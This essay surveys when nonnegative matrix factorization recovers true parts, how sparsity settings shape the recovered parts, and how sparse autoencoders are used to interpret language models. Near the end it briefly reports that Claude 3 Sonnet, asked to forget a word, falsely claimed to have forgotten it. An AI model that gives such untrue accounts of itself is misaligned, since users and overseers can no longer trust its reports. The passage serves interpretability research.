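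These are worst cases, and particular kinds of data can be much easier. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the data for any fixed number of elements r. It has little practical use because the exponent in the bound is r²2^r, or 72 for three elements, and the paper also shows that substantial improvement is unlikely. But if the dictionary is separable, a different algorithm finds the factorization in time that is also polynomial in r, and it tolerates some noise.

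Text makes it easiest to see why separability helps. Suppose each topic has a word that appears in no other topic. That word's count in each document is then proportional to how much the document uses the topic, and every other word's counts are a non-negative mixture of the counts of these special words. The algorithm can find the codes by looking for words whose counts are not mixtures of other words' counts, and then solve for the dictionary. This doesn't require the factorization to be unique. The images (2, 1) and (1, 2) have many factorizations, but the algorithm would return (1, 0) and (0, 1), because only those give each element a pixel that the other doesn't use. It recovers the true parts if they are separable, but otherwise it may not.

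Other researchers often use "separability" for a related condition, in which each element has a pure example, a data point that uses only that element. Barez and colleagues describe separability this way. Swapping the rows and columns of X turns one condition into the other. Fu and colleagues recount that remote sensing specialists relied on pure examples well before 2003, because satellite images often have pixels that cover only one material. The two conditions make different demands on real data, because a private word is a property of a topic, while a pure example depends on which documents are in the collection.

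### Weaker conditions for a single answer

Laurberg and colleagues found a condition that every unique NMF must satisfy, at least when the data span as many dimensions as there are elements. For any two elements, each must appear in some image without the other. Each must also include some pixel that the other does not. Swimmer's torso fails this condition too, since no image shows a limb without the torso.

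The condition on the images reappears as "subset-separability" in *Intersecting Faces* (Ge and Zou, 2015), which bases an algorithm on it. The algorithm looks for faces of the cone that contain many data points and locates each element where several of these faces meet, so it doesn't need pure examples. Ge and Zou proved that it finds the true elements in polynomial time if the points on these faces are well spread and other points don't line up by accident.

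In simulations with little noise, Ge and Zou's algorithm recovered the dictionary more accurately than a method based on separability and a standard iterative one. At a noise level of about 12.5 percent, the three were equally accurate. Ge and Zou also tested their algorithm on real DNA measurements from five types of blood cell, but they mixed the measurements on a computer according to their own model. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can handle realistic dictionaries, but it doesn't show whether real tissue samples have suitable codes.

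The pairwise condition does not ensure uniqueness. The six images of Laurberg and colleagues satisfy it at α = 0.5, yet NMF has two answers there. Their guarantee of uniqueness requires either pure examples or private pixels, plus a stronger version of the pairwise condition for the other matrix. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014), in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, found a guarantee that requires neither pure examples nor private pixels. Researchers now call their requirement the sufficiently scattered condition.

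With three elements, one can rescale each code so that its entries sum to one and plot it in an equilateral triangle whose corners represent the pure examples. The codes are sufficiently scattered if the smallest convex shape around them contains the triangle's inscribed circle and they meet a technical requirement that excludes some borderline cases. Donoho and Stodden had already used a cone of this shape to show that data need not fill the orthant. No smaller triangle can contain the circle, so no other triangle fits between the circle and the original triangle. If the codes and the pixels, plotted in the corresponding way, both meet this condition, the NMF is unique.

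In the six-image example, the codes form a hexagon with two corners on each side of the triangle. Near each corner of the triangle, the hexagon stops where the leading element's share is 1/(1 + α), while the circle extends to a share of 2/3. At α = 0.3 the hexagon reaches 0.77 and contains the circle. At α = 0.5 it only touches the circle, and at α = 0.7 it cuts through the circle. This matches Laurberg and colleagues' finding of one answer at 0.3 and more than one at 0.5 and 0.7. With only two elements, the condition amounts to requiring pure examples, which is why (1, 0) and (0, 1) mattered so much in the two-pixel case.

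The condition also requires a minimum number of zeros. Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, note that each of the r elements must be absent from at least r − 1 data points. By symmetry, each must also be zero in at least r − 1 pixels. Each of Lee and Seung's 49 face elements must therefore be absent from at least 48 of the 2,429 photographs and zero in at least 48 of the 361 pixels. Their elements are mostly empty and would very likely meet these minimums, but a matrix can have enough zeros and still fail the full condition.

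### How often real data meet the conditions

Researchers disagree about how often real data are separable. Arora and colleagues write that separability "is believed to hold in many practical settings", at least approximately. As an example, they credit the topic-modeling researcher David Blei with the observation that topic models fitted to text usually satisfy it. This is evidence about the fitted models, not directly about the documents. Four years later Rong Ge, one of Arora's three coauthors, was less optimistic. Ge and Zou call the pure-example version very strict and say that it might hold for some document collections but is unlikely to hold in other engineering and biomedical applications. It is rarer still for both matrices to be separable, and *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) states that most data sets don't satisfy this condition. *Iterative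 Geometric Structure Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Scheme*, which deals with gene activity in mixed tissue, also calls it too strong for practical use, especially with noisy data.

The scattered condition is easier to meet, but usually only one of the two matrices meets it. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), codes typically satisfy it because they are sparse, while dictionaries often don't, for instance in imaging and recommender systems. A material on the ground reflects some light at most wavelengths, so its spectrum has few zeros. This helps explain why plain NMF usually does poorly on satellite images.

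Real data also never fit the model exactly. Laurberg and colleagues proved that when the underlying NMF is unique, a small error in the data causes only a small error in the parts. They then tested larger errors on pictures of a man, a dog and the sun in all seven combinations. Random noise made the recovered pictures gradually noisier. A second kind of error simulated objects hiding one another, so where the man and the dog overlapped, the image showed only one of them instead of their sum. Once this error was large enough, the three recovered elements abruptly changed to the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself. Objects in ordinary photographs often hide one another, so this problem may matter more in practice than random noise.

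When the dictionary isn't scattered enough, a common remedy is minimum-volume NMF, which chooses the narrowest cone that contains the data. This method requires only the codes to be sufficiently scattered. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) studies how well it handles noise under a somewhat stricter version of that condition.

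Checking the scattered condition is NP-hard, but Gillis and Luce found that general optimization software can do it when there are few elements. They ran minimum-volume NMF on five widely used satellite and aerial images with three to seven materials each, then checked the codes. The codes for three images passed and were 45 to 53 percent zeros, while the codes for the other two failed and were 40 percent zeros. No check took longer than 15 seconds. With 20 elements, many of their artificial test cases ran past a five-minute limit, so a full check of Lee and Seung's 49 face elements or 200 topics would probably take too long.

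The true codes are unknown, so the software checks the codes that the algorithm found. A pass shows that no other minimum-volume factorization rebuilds the same approximation of the data, but not that the elements generated the data. For example, the narrowest cone containing the images (2, 1) and (1, 2) has those two images as its edges. Each image is then a pure example of one element, so the codes pass the check even if someone made both images by adding up single pixels.

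## The view that the sparsity constraint chooses the parts

Minimum-volume NMF gets a single answer by requiring the cone to be as narrow as possible. In 2004 Patrik Hoyer added a different requirement, because NMF had failed to find parts in a second set of faces. He let the user fix how sparse the dictionary or the codes must be. The change worked, but his experiments also showed that the same photographs can yield either noses and mouths or whole faces, depending on the sparsity level the user chooses.

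### The faces that gave no parts

Lee and Seung's photographs came from MIT's CBCL collection. The second set was the ORL database, from a laboratory in Cambridge, England. *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2001) reported the whole-face elements that Hoyer later confirmed. *ORL Images (examples.orl_images)*, a later example for users of the Nimfa software library, reports the same outcome with 25 elements.

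Li and colleagues mainly blamed the looser alignment of these photographs. That fits Lee and Seung's reasoning, because if the mouth falls on different pixels in different photographs, no fixed group of pixels brightens together. The error measure may also have mattered. *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition* (Spratling, 2006) surveys studies in which the CBCL parts came from the version of NMF that minimizes divergence, while the whole ORL faces came from the squared-error version. But according to Nimfa, both versions find parts in the CBCL faces, so alignment is the more likely cause.

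Li and colleagues' remedy, local NMF, favors codes with many zeros and elements that cover as many pixels as possible, but it also pushes the elements to be at right angles to each other. Two non-negative images are at right angles only if no pixel is bright in both, so this effectively bans overlap. If 49 elements divided the 361 pixels of a CBCL face without overlapping, each would cover about seven on average. Local NMF did produce local elements on the ORL faces, but with that rule it could hardly have produced anything else, so the result is weak evidence that the faces themselves divide into those parts.

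### Hoyer's measure of sparseness

Hoyer scores a list x of n numbers by comparing the sum of their absolute values, L1, with the length of the vector, L2, which is the square root of the sum of their squares:

sparseness(x) = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

With four numbers, √n is 2 and the denominator is 1. For (1, 0, 0, 0), L1 and L2 are both 1, so the sparseness is 1. For (1, 1, 0, 0), L1 is 2 and L2 is √2, so the sparseness is about 0.59. For (1, 1, 1, 1), L1 is 4 and L2 is 2, so the sparseness is 0. Halving every number halves both L1 and L2, so the sparseness stays the same, whereas a bare L1 penalty can be reduced just by shrinking the numbers.

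If k of the n pixels are equally bright and the rest are black, the formula becomes (√n − √k)/(√n − 1), so each sparseness setting corresponds to an area. In a CBCL photograph, which has 361 pixels, a sparseness of 0.8 corresponds to about 21 pixels and a sparseness of 0.2 to about 237, or two thirds of the image. These numbers are approximate because real elements fade at the edges.

Hoyer applies the same score to the codes, but along the rows of H. Each row holds the amounts of one element across all the images, so the setting limits how many images an element appears in. It does not directly limit the number of elements in each image, which is what a TopK encoder limits in an SAE. For the 2,429 CBCL photographs, a code sparseness of 0.8 is the score an element would get if it were used equally in about 114 photographs and not at all in the rest. With 49 elements, that averages between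 two and three elements per photograph.

### How the algorithm enforces the setting

Hoyer's algorithm starts from random positive matrices and improves the dictionary W and the codes H in turn. It updates a matrix without a sparseness constraint using Lee and Seung's multiplicative rule for squared error. For a constrained dictionary, it takes a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, then replaces each dictionary element with the closest non-negative vector that has the same length and the required sparseness. If the error has not gone down, it tries a smaller step. It updates constrained codes the same way, row by row, except that each row always has length one.

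Suppose a step has left a four-pixel element at (4, 2, 2, 1). Its length is 5, its sum is 9 and its sparseness is 0.2, but the user wants 0.6. If the length stays at 5, the sum has to fall to 7. The algorithm first subtracts 0.5 from every pixel, which gives (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5). This vector is too short, so the algorithm moves all the pixels away from their average until the length is 5 again, at about (4.62, 1.34, 1.34, −0.30). The last pixel is now negative, so the algorithm fixes it at zero and subtracts the same amount from each of the other three to bring the sum back to 7. It then moves those three away from their average until the length is 5 again. This gives about (4.74, 1.13, 1.13, 0), which meets every requirement. In Hoyer's tests, with vectors of up to 10,000 entries, this procedure never needed more than ten rounds.

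The brightest pixel is now brighter relative to the others, and the dimmest is black. Every dictionary element ends up with exactly the sparseness the user chose, so the photographs can affect which pixels stay bright but not how concentrated the brightness is.

### What the settings produced

| Images | Sparseness setting | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| CBCL faces | None (plain NMF) | Local parts |
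| CBCL faces | Dictionary 0.8 | Local parts |
| CBCL faces | Codes 0.8 | Whole faces |
| CBCL faces | Dictionary 0.2 | Spread over the face |
| ORL faces | None (plain NMF) | Whole faces |
| ORL faces | Dictionary 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 | Increasingly local |
| Natural image patches | None (plain NMF) | Round blobs |
| Natural image patches | Codes 0.85 | Oriented edges |

On the CBCL faces, plain NMF already gives dictionary elements with an average sparseness slightly below 0.8, so setting it to 0.8 changed little. When Hoyer applied the 0.8 setting to the codes instead, he got whole faces like those from vector quantization. He explains that when the codes are sparse, each coefficient has to represent more of the image. If only two or three elements can be used for a photograph, each has to cover a large share of the face, and vector quantization is the extreme case. The setting of 0.2 on the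 dictionary rules out small parts because an element with such low sparseness must have nonzero values over most of the image.

Hoyer says in the text that the result for the ORL faces is not very sensitive to the exact level of sparseness. That is hard to reconcile with his caption to the pictures, which describes the elements switching from global to local as the sparseness rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In a large image, an evenly lit element with sparseness s covers roughly (1 − s)² of the pixels, which is about a quarter of the image at 0.5 and about 6 percent at 0.75. The result may well be stable near 0.75, but it isn't stable over the whole range from 0.5 to 0.75.

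Hoyer first filtered the slow changes in brightness out of the natural images. Edges have both a light and a dark side, so he put the remaining positive and negative contrasts in separate channels, much as the retina does, which made all the data non-negative. Plain NMF built the patches from what he calls "simple, dull, circular 'blobs'". When he required sparse codes and left the dictionary unconstrained, he got elements that represent edges and lines at various angles. Hoyer reports that two other sparse variants, including local NMF, did not produce oriented elements on these patches, but he doesn't show the results.

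Sparse codes probably had the same effect on natural images and faces. One edge can replace several blobs in a row, just as one whole face can replace several parts. Researchers judge these results by standards that come from outside the factorization. They consider edges correct for natural images because the early visual system uses similar features, and they consider whole faces a failure to find parts.

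Hoyer wrote that the choice of which matrix to constrain "must be made by the experimenter", and did not claim that one setting works everywhere. In his medical example, each column of X lists one patient's symptoms and the dictionary elements are diseases. Most diseases are rare but can cause many symptoms, so a doctor should constrain the codes to be sparse and leave the dictionary unconstrained. For pictures of objects, he suggested making both sparse, because an object appears in few images and covers only a small part of each. This reasoning is sound when the experimenter already knows such things about the data, but it is much less help to someone using the factorization to discover them.

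### Tests with known parts

Nobody has a list of the true parts of a face, so researchers test these methods on images they make from known parts, usually bars. In *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002), Hoyer used three-by-three-pixel images built from ten elements: the six single rows and columns and the four double ones. His method, which was simpler at that time, added an L1 penalty on the codes to the squared error, required every element to have length one, and kept everything non-negative.

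With ten elements, the penalized method found all ten bars. Plain NMF found the six single bars when given six elements, but missed some of them when given ten. A double bar is two single bars side by side, so six elements already rebuild every image perfectly, and learning the four double bars would not reduce plain NMF's reconstruction error. The L1 penalty favors learning them because, as with a plus b in the toy images, using one element for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than using two.

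This is a clear success for sparsity, but it depends on how Hoyer made the images. If he had used only the six single bars, and two neighbors had sometimes appeared together by chance, the reduction in the penalty would have been the same. The penalty therefore does not distinguish a real double bar from two single bars that often appear together by chance.

Spratling ran a larger comparison in 2006, with eight versions of NMF and two versions of a neural network he had helped to develop. In the standard test, each image has eight by eight pixels, and each of the 16 possible bars (eight rows and eight columns) is lit with a probability of one in eight. Where two bars cross, the pixel is no brighter than the rest of either bar, as if one hid part of the other, which breaks NMF's assumption that parts add up. Spratling gave each method 32 elements, repeated every test 25 times with new images,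 and counted how many different bars each method found.

With 100 training images, most versions of NMF did poorly, and their elements were often random pieces of a bar or several copies of the same bar. Hoyer's 2004 method found an average of 15.7 of the 16 bars with a dictionary sparseness of 0.5, and all 16 when Spratling also set the code sparseness to 0.7. The neural network found an average of 15.9, or 14.6 when its weights could not be negative. With 400 images, Hoyer's 2002 method also found every bar in every trial.

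Spratling's scoring was fairly lenient. To count as a bar, an element needed twice as much total weight on that row or column as on any other, and its smallest weight there had to exceed the element's average positive weight. A perfect bar of eight pixels out of 64 has a sparseness of about 0.74, so an element held at 0.5 must have some weight outside the bar. Giving every other pixel 9 percent of the bar's weight per pixel would lower the sparseness to about 0.5. The scores therefore show that the method found the right bars, but not that it recovered their exact shapes.

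Plain NMF did much better when Spratling stopped the bars from hiding each other, either by adding their pixel values where they crossed or by never showing rows and columns in the same image. Both versions of plain NMF then generally found the bars. This supports Donoho and Stodden's emphasis on the data, since the same algorithm succeeded or failed depending on whether the images fitted its model. With bars two pixels wide, which hide more of each other, plain NMF did worse than in the standard test, but three of the versions with sparsity still succeeded, so sparsity can evidently make up for some mismatch between the model and the images.

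Local NMF failed on every version of the test. Every row crosses every column, so a dictionary that forbids overlap between its elements can't contain all 16 bars. The same constraint had produced local elements on the ORL faces.

In the hardest test, the bars differed in size and frequency. Each image was 16 by 16 pixels, and in each direction seven bars were one pixel wide and one was nine pixels wide. Horizontal bars appeared in one image in eight and vertical bars in one in 32. No version of NMF found all the bars reliably. Hoyer's 2002 method found them all in one trial out of 25, and the neural network with negative weights did so in 18.

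Spratling gives two reasons for the failures. The wide bars hide much of what lies behind them, which defeats methods that only add. The methods that fix the sparseness of the dictionary also require every part to be about the same size. By Hoyer's formula, a narrow bar, which covers 16 of the 256 pixels, has a sparseness of 0.8, while a wide bar, which covers 144, has a sparseness of about 0.27, so no single setting fits both. Similarly, fixing the sparseness of the codes requires every part to appear about equally often. In 400 images, the common bars would have a code sparseness of about 0.68 and the rare ones about 0.87.

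Spratling also tried a wide range of settings for Hoyer's 2004 method. On the same task, it found anywhere from all of the bars in every trial to none in any trial, depending on the settings. No combination of settings found all the bars when they were of unequal size. He had picked 0.5 and 0.7 because they gave the best results overall, which he could do only because he knew what the bars looked like.

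### Whether a good setting reveals parts that were already there

A defender of sparsity could accept all of this and still argue that the parts exist in the data whatever the sparsity setting, just as a specimen exists whatever the focus of the microscope. On this view, one setting shows the parts clearly and most others blur them, so the whole faces and the spread-out elements are results of a wrong setting.

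There are good reasons to think this. Hoyer's score does not depend on where the pixels are, so the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) both score 0.59. A setting of 0.8 therefore limits the extent of each element but does not require its bright pixels to be connected, let alone to form a mouth. If they do form a mouth, that pattern must have come from the photographs. In the standard bars test, a suitable setting also found parts that were really in the data, where plain NMF had returned fragments.

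Adjusting sparsity differs from focusing a picture because the user may have no way to tell which setting is right. With the bars, Spratling could check the result against the true answer. With faces, the user stops adjusting when the elements look like noses. Someone who wanted typical faces for a recognition system would stop at the setting that gives whole faces, and nothing in the photographs would show that this was a mistake. Hoyer did not report reconstruction errors for the competing CBCL dictionaries, but a lower error wouldn't have identified the true parts. In his 2002 experiment, the six single bars reconstructed the data without error but left out four of the ten parts.

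Spratling goes further and argues that the face parts are artifacts. He trained his neural network on the CBCL photographs, and each of its 32 units learned the average of a group of similar faces. Large groups of these photographs share nearly the same pattern of pixels, so he concludes that the data support the whole pattern. In his view, NMF's constraints make it split this pattern into arbitrary pieces, as it split the bars into random fragments.

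This goes beyond his evidence. His network was better at finding bars, but it is biased toward recurring patterns, so its results also depend on an assumption about what counts as a part. Neither the whole faces it learned nor the NMF result shows whether faces have parts. Plain NMF also produced fragments mainly where bars hid each other, and there is much less of that overlap in frontal photographs of faces. The bar experiments do show that a local element need not be meaningful, so the locality of the face elements can't settle the question.

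The bars of unequal size are a bigger problem for the microscope view, because the parts are known but no single sparseness setting recovers them all. Faces are probably more like this case than the standard test, since, as Spratling notes, the eyes and the hair both matter for recognizing a face and differ greatly in size. A fixed sparseness of 0.8 would favor parts close to one size, and the user would see a tidy dictionary with no sign that anything was missing.

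It therefore seems that the user's setting selects the kind of part, roughly its size or how often it appears, and the data determine which particular parts of that kind emerge. Sometimes the setting and the data together still allow more than one answer. *Topological Regularisation of Non-negative Matrix Factorisation* (de Jong van Lier, Kaji and Kim, 2026) gives an example with a row of five pixels. The elements (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) add up to the same image as (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). All four elements have two bright pixels, so every measure of sparsity that ignores position rates the two pairs equally. Most people would prefer the first pair, because the bright pixels in each element are next to each other.

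De Jong van Lier and colleagues turned that preference into a penalty. They lower a brightness threshold from the maximum and track the separate bright patches that appear. Each extra patch adds a penalty, which is larger the further the threshold falls before the patch merges with another. In (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), two patches appear at a threshold of 1 and merge only at 0, so the penalty is 1, while (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) has a single patch and no penalty.

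They tested the method on six images of Korean syllables, built from five letters that recur in different combinations. The average cosine similarity between each letter and its matching dictionary element was 0.9999 with the connectedness penalty and 0.8093 with plain NMF. An L1 penalty on the dictionary still left mixtures of letters. But plain NMF had the smaller reconstruction error, about 0.0000002 per pixel against 0.0034 with the connectedness penalty, so a user who chose by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong dictionary.

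In another of their tests, the parts were overlapping groups of points in a network, with every point in a group linked to every other. The L1 penalty recovered these groups as well as their own method did, while plain NMF returned mixtures, so sparsity was enough here even though it had not been for the letters. Favoring connectedness suited the letters because each was a single connected shape, but it would count against an element that showed a pair of eyes. De Jong van Lier and colleagues accept that the user has to choose a penalty that reflects the structure of interest and decide how much weight to give it against accuracy.

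## The case for sparse features in neural networks

With photographs, the user has to decide what counts as a part before choosing a penalty. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models think they are in a better position. They argue that single neurons mix unrelated meanings, that SAE features are much easier to label than neurons, and that changing a feature changes the model's output in the way its label predicts. They also have a theory of why a network's features should be sparse.

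### Neurons that mix meanings

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) compute the activations of many neurons. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. In a small language model described by Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an image model, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

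The usual explanation is superposition, which works only if most features are inactive most of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that if a network uses superposition, each activation vector should be a sum of a few directions from a long list, so sparse dictionary learning is a natural way to look for those directions. Sparsity here follows from a hypothesis about the network, whereas Hoyer had to justify sparse codes from what he already knew about images or diseases. However, the hypothesis doesn't specify how sparse the codes should be.

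Bricken and colleagues first hoped to avoid the problem by training networks with sparse neurons, but the neurons still mixed meanings even when only one could be active at a time. They explain this with a network that has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different correct token. If the neuron turns on only in the first context, the network predicts perfectly there but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on in the first two contexts, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favors the lower loss, so the neuron ends up responding to two contexts.

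The neuron in this example mixes meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues left the network unchanged and decomposed its activations afterwards. A sparse autoencoder minimizes squared error, which doesn't necessarily reward mixed meanings in the same way.

### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, which they called perhaps the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements, and studied one with 4,096 elements most closely. More training data made the features seem sharper and easier to interpret, but that was a subjective judgment. They looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, as the loss does for most networks, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

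A person also rated how well explanations fitted neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Features scored much higher. This made a strong case that SAEs could find readable features in a very small model, but left open whether they would work in a large one.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They decomposed the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) at the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract features.

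The three SAEs in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million elements and were trained with an L1 penalty. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2 percent of the elements in the smallest SAE were never active, compared with 65 percent in the largest. That left the largest with about 12 million working elements.

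To test whether features were easier to label than neurons, Templeton and colleagues picked 100 of each at random. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation for each one and then used it to predict activations on text it had not seen when writing the explanation. Its predictions were significantly better for features on average. Most features also weren't just copies of neurons, since 82 percent of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

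Templeton and colleagues examined a few hand-picked features more closely. One fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and even in images, although they had trained the SAE only on text. The text was nearly always about the bridge when the feature fired strongly, but sometimes about other San Francisco landmarks when it fired weakly. They had more trouble checking whether a feature fires on all the text that fits its label, because they couldn't easily generate an unbiased sample of such text.

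### Changing what a feature does

Templeton and colleagues then clamped features, replacing a feature's coefficient with a chosen value while the model ran. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Another feature fired on errors in computer code, such as division by zero or a misspelled variable name. It responded to the misspelling "rihgt" in three programming languages but not in ordinary English. When the researchers set this feature to three times its maximum value, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made Sonnet give the result that faulty code would have produced without the error. A third feature fired on functions that add numbers. When the researchers turned it up, Sonnet gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

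These results are impressive because the researchers had labeled the features from the inputs that activated them, and the interventions then changed the output to match the labels. But setting a coefficient to ten times its natural maximum puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. The experiment shows that a direction can cause a behavior, which is weaker than showing that the model normally uses it for that behavior.

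Setting an active feature to zero comes closer to testing what the feature does in normal use. Templeton and colleagues did this while Sonnet completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that most favored "Sacramento" over "Albany" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as they should. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, they found mostly features of the input or the output and no interesting steps in between.

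### The limits Templeton and colleagues stated

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their SAE's training objective, a mixture of reconstruction error and an L1 penalty, was only a proxy for the interpretable features they wanted. They did not know how to balance the two terms or how they would recognize a good balance. Superposition gives a reason to want sparsity, but Hoyer's problem of choosing how much to impose remains.

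The dictionaries were also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of them. Templeton and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency in the training data is slightly below one divided by the number of working elements in the dictionary. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working elements to have that chance.

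This resembles Spratling's bar experiments, in which methods had difficulty with parts that appeared at very different rates. The model, and even the SAE, may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, so a list of the SAE's features can't be treated as a complete list of the concepts the model represents. For example, one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City.

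Templeton and colleagues thought the complete set of features might be orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found. They estimated that extracting all the features would take much more computing power than training the model had. They also suspected that some features are spread across several layers, in which case an SAE trained at one layer can capture only part of each.

### What this case has that the face experiment lacked

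The interventions are the clearest advance over the face experiment because they test whether the network uses a given part. The face experiment could not include such a test, since a set of photographs does not compute anything with its parts.

The evidence that features are readable is better for sparse autoencoders than for non-negative matrix factorization, because Templeton and colleagues tested randomly chosen features on held-out text, whereas Lee and Seung judged their elements by eye. That test still can't show that the dictionary is unique or that it contains the model's true features. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn partly different features, and comparisons with baselines simpler than neurons may matter more than comparisons with neurons.

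The theory behind sparse features is the most disputed of these advantages. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit in Inception v1 that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

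On this account, most neurons grow from one meaning into related ones. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in Inception v1 on the network's design and on weak tools. In a version with newer design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and found that about 90 percent of these sides had one main function.

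As Cammarata says, that figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. If it holds up, it weakens the argument that researchers need a large SAE before they can understand a network at all. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes a related finding from Goodfire that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a model divided into specialist subnetworks raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Neither result shows that SAE features are wrong, because a network could have both readable neurons and other readable directions.

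### A direct descendant of NMF

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Or Shafran, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva use semi-NMF to split MLP activations into a few hundred features. They cite Lee and Seung's finding that non-negativity encourages parts-based representations, and write that semi-NMF keeps this benefit.

Lee and Seung's argument doesn't cover semi-NMF, though, and a restriction that Shafran and colleagues add probably helps more. They keep only the few largest entries of each dictionary element, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero, so each feature combines only a few neurons. This is closer to Hoyer's sparse dictionary than to an SAE, which makes the codes sparse.

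The researchers tested semi-NMF on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 Small. To test concept detection, they had a language model label each feature from the inputs that activated it most, then write five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones. They measured how closely the activations in each sentence matched the feature's direction. For more than 75 percent of the semi-NMF features, the match was closer in the sentences that fit the label than in the neutral ones. This is a fairly weak test, because a feature with a meaningless label would pass about half the time.

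Semi-NMF did about as well as publicly available SAEs on this test, or better. But the methods had different features with different labels, so they were not detecting the same concepts. Semi-NMF also beat SAEs that had the same number of elements and were trained on the same data. Bricken and colleagues had found that SAEs improve with more data, so a small data set may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

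Shafran and colleagues found that semi-NMF features steered the models better than SAE features or difference-in-means, a supervised method that takes the average activation on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. They had the models continue the words "I think that" while adjusting one feature, and generated eight continuations at each of seven strengths in both directions. A language model scored how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Each feature's score came from its best combination of strength and direction, so it reflects how well the feature steers under favorable settings.

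Shafran and colleagues then applied semi-NMF to the features themselves. It merged narrow features, such as those for JavaScript and Python, into a broader one for programming. Features for different weekdays shared a core group of neurons and differed in a few others. These results support the idea that groups of neurons have a useful structure, and show again that the number of elements affects how broad the parts are.

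### Useful without being unique or true

Someone can doubt that SAE features are a network's real building blocks and still want to use them. On this view, a dictionary is good if it helps people find, predict or change a model's behavior, even if another dictionary would do the same job. Templeton and colleagues come close to this position when they call features and superposition "a pragmatically useful theory" that has had little testing.

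"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives two reasons why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should be useful. An SAE only has to be trained once, after which a researcher can search millions of features with a few prompts. It can also turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have forgotten. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers set that feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

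Claiming that sparse features are useful is more modest than claiming that they are true, and easier to test against alternatives. In a small comparison, Templeton and colleagues tested features against directions built by subtracting the activations on one or a few negative examples from those on positive examples. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer Sonnet in the expected way even where features had succeeded. They warned that the comparison covered only cases with very few examples.

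### Tests on practical tasks

Later comparisons with more examples were much less favorable to SAEs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced *AxBench*, a benchmark that tests how well each method can detect a concept or bring it out in a model's writing. SAEs were not competitive at either task on the two Gemma models tested. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection, and asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer.

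In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs in conditions where they should have had an advantage. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, on 113 data sets, and made the task harder by using few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. A probe built on readable features might be expected to need fewer examples and be less affected by flaws in the data. SAE probes won on some data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

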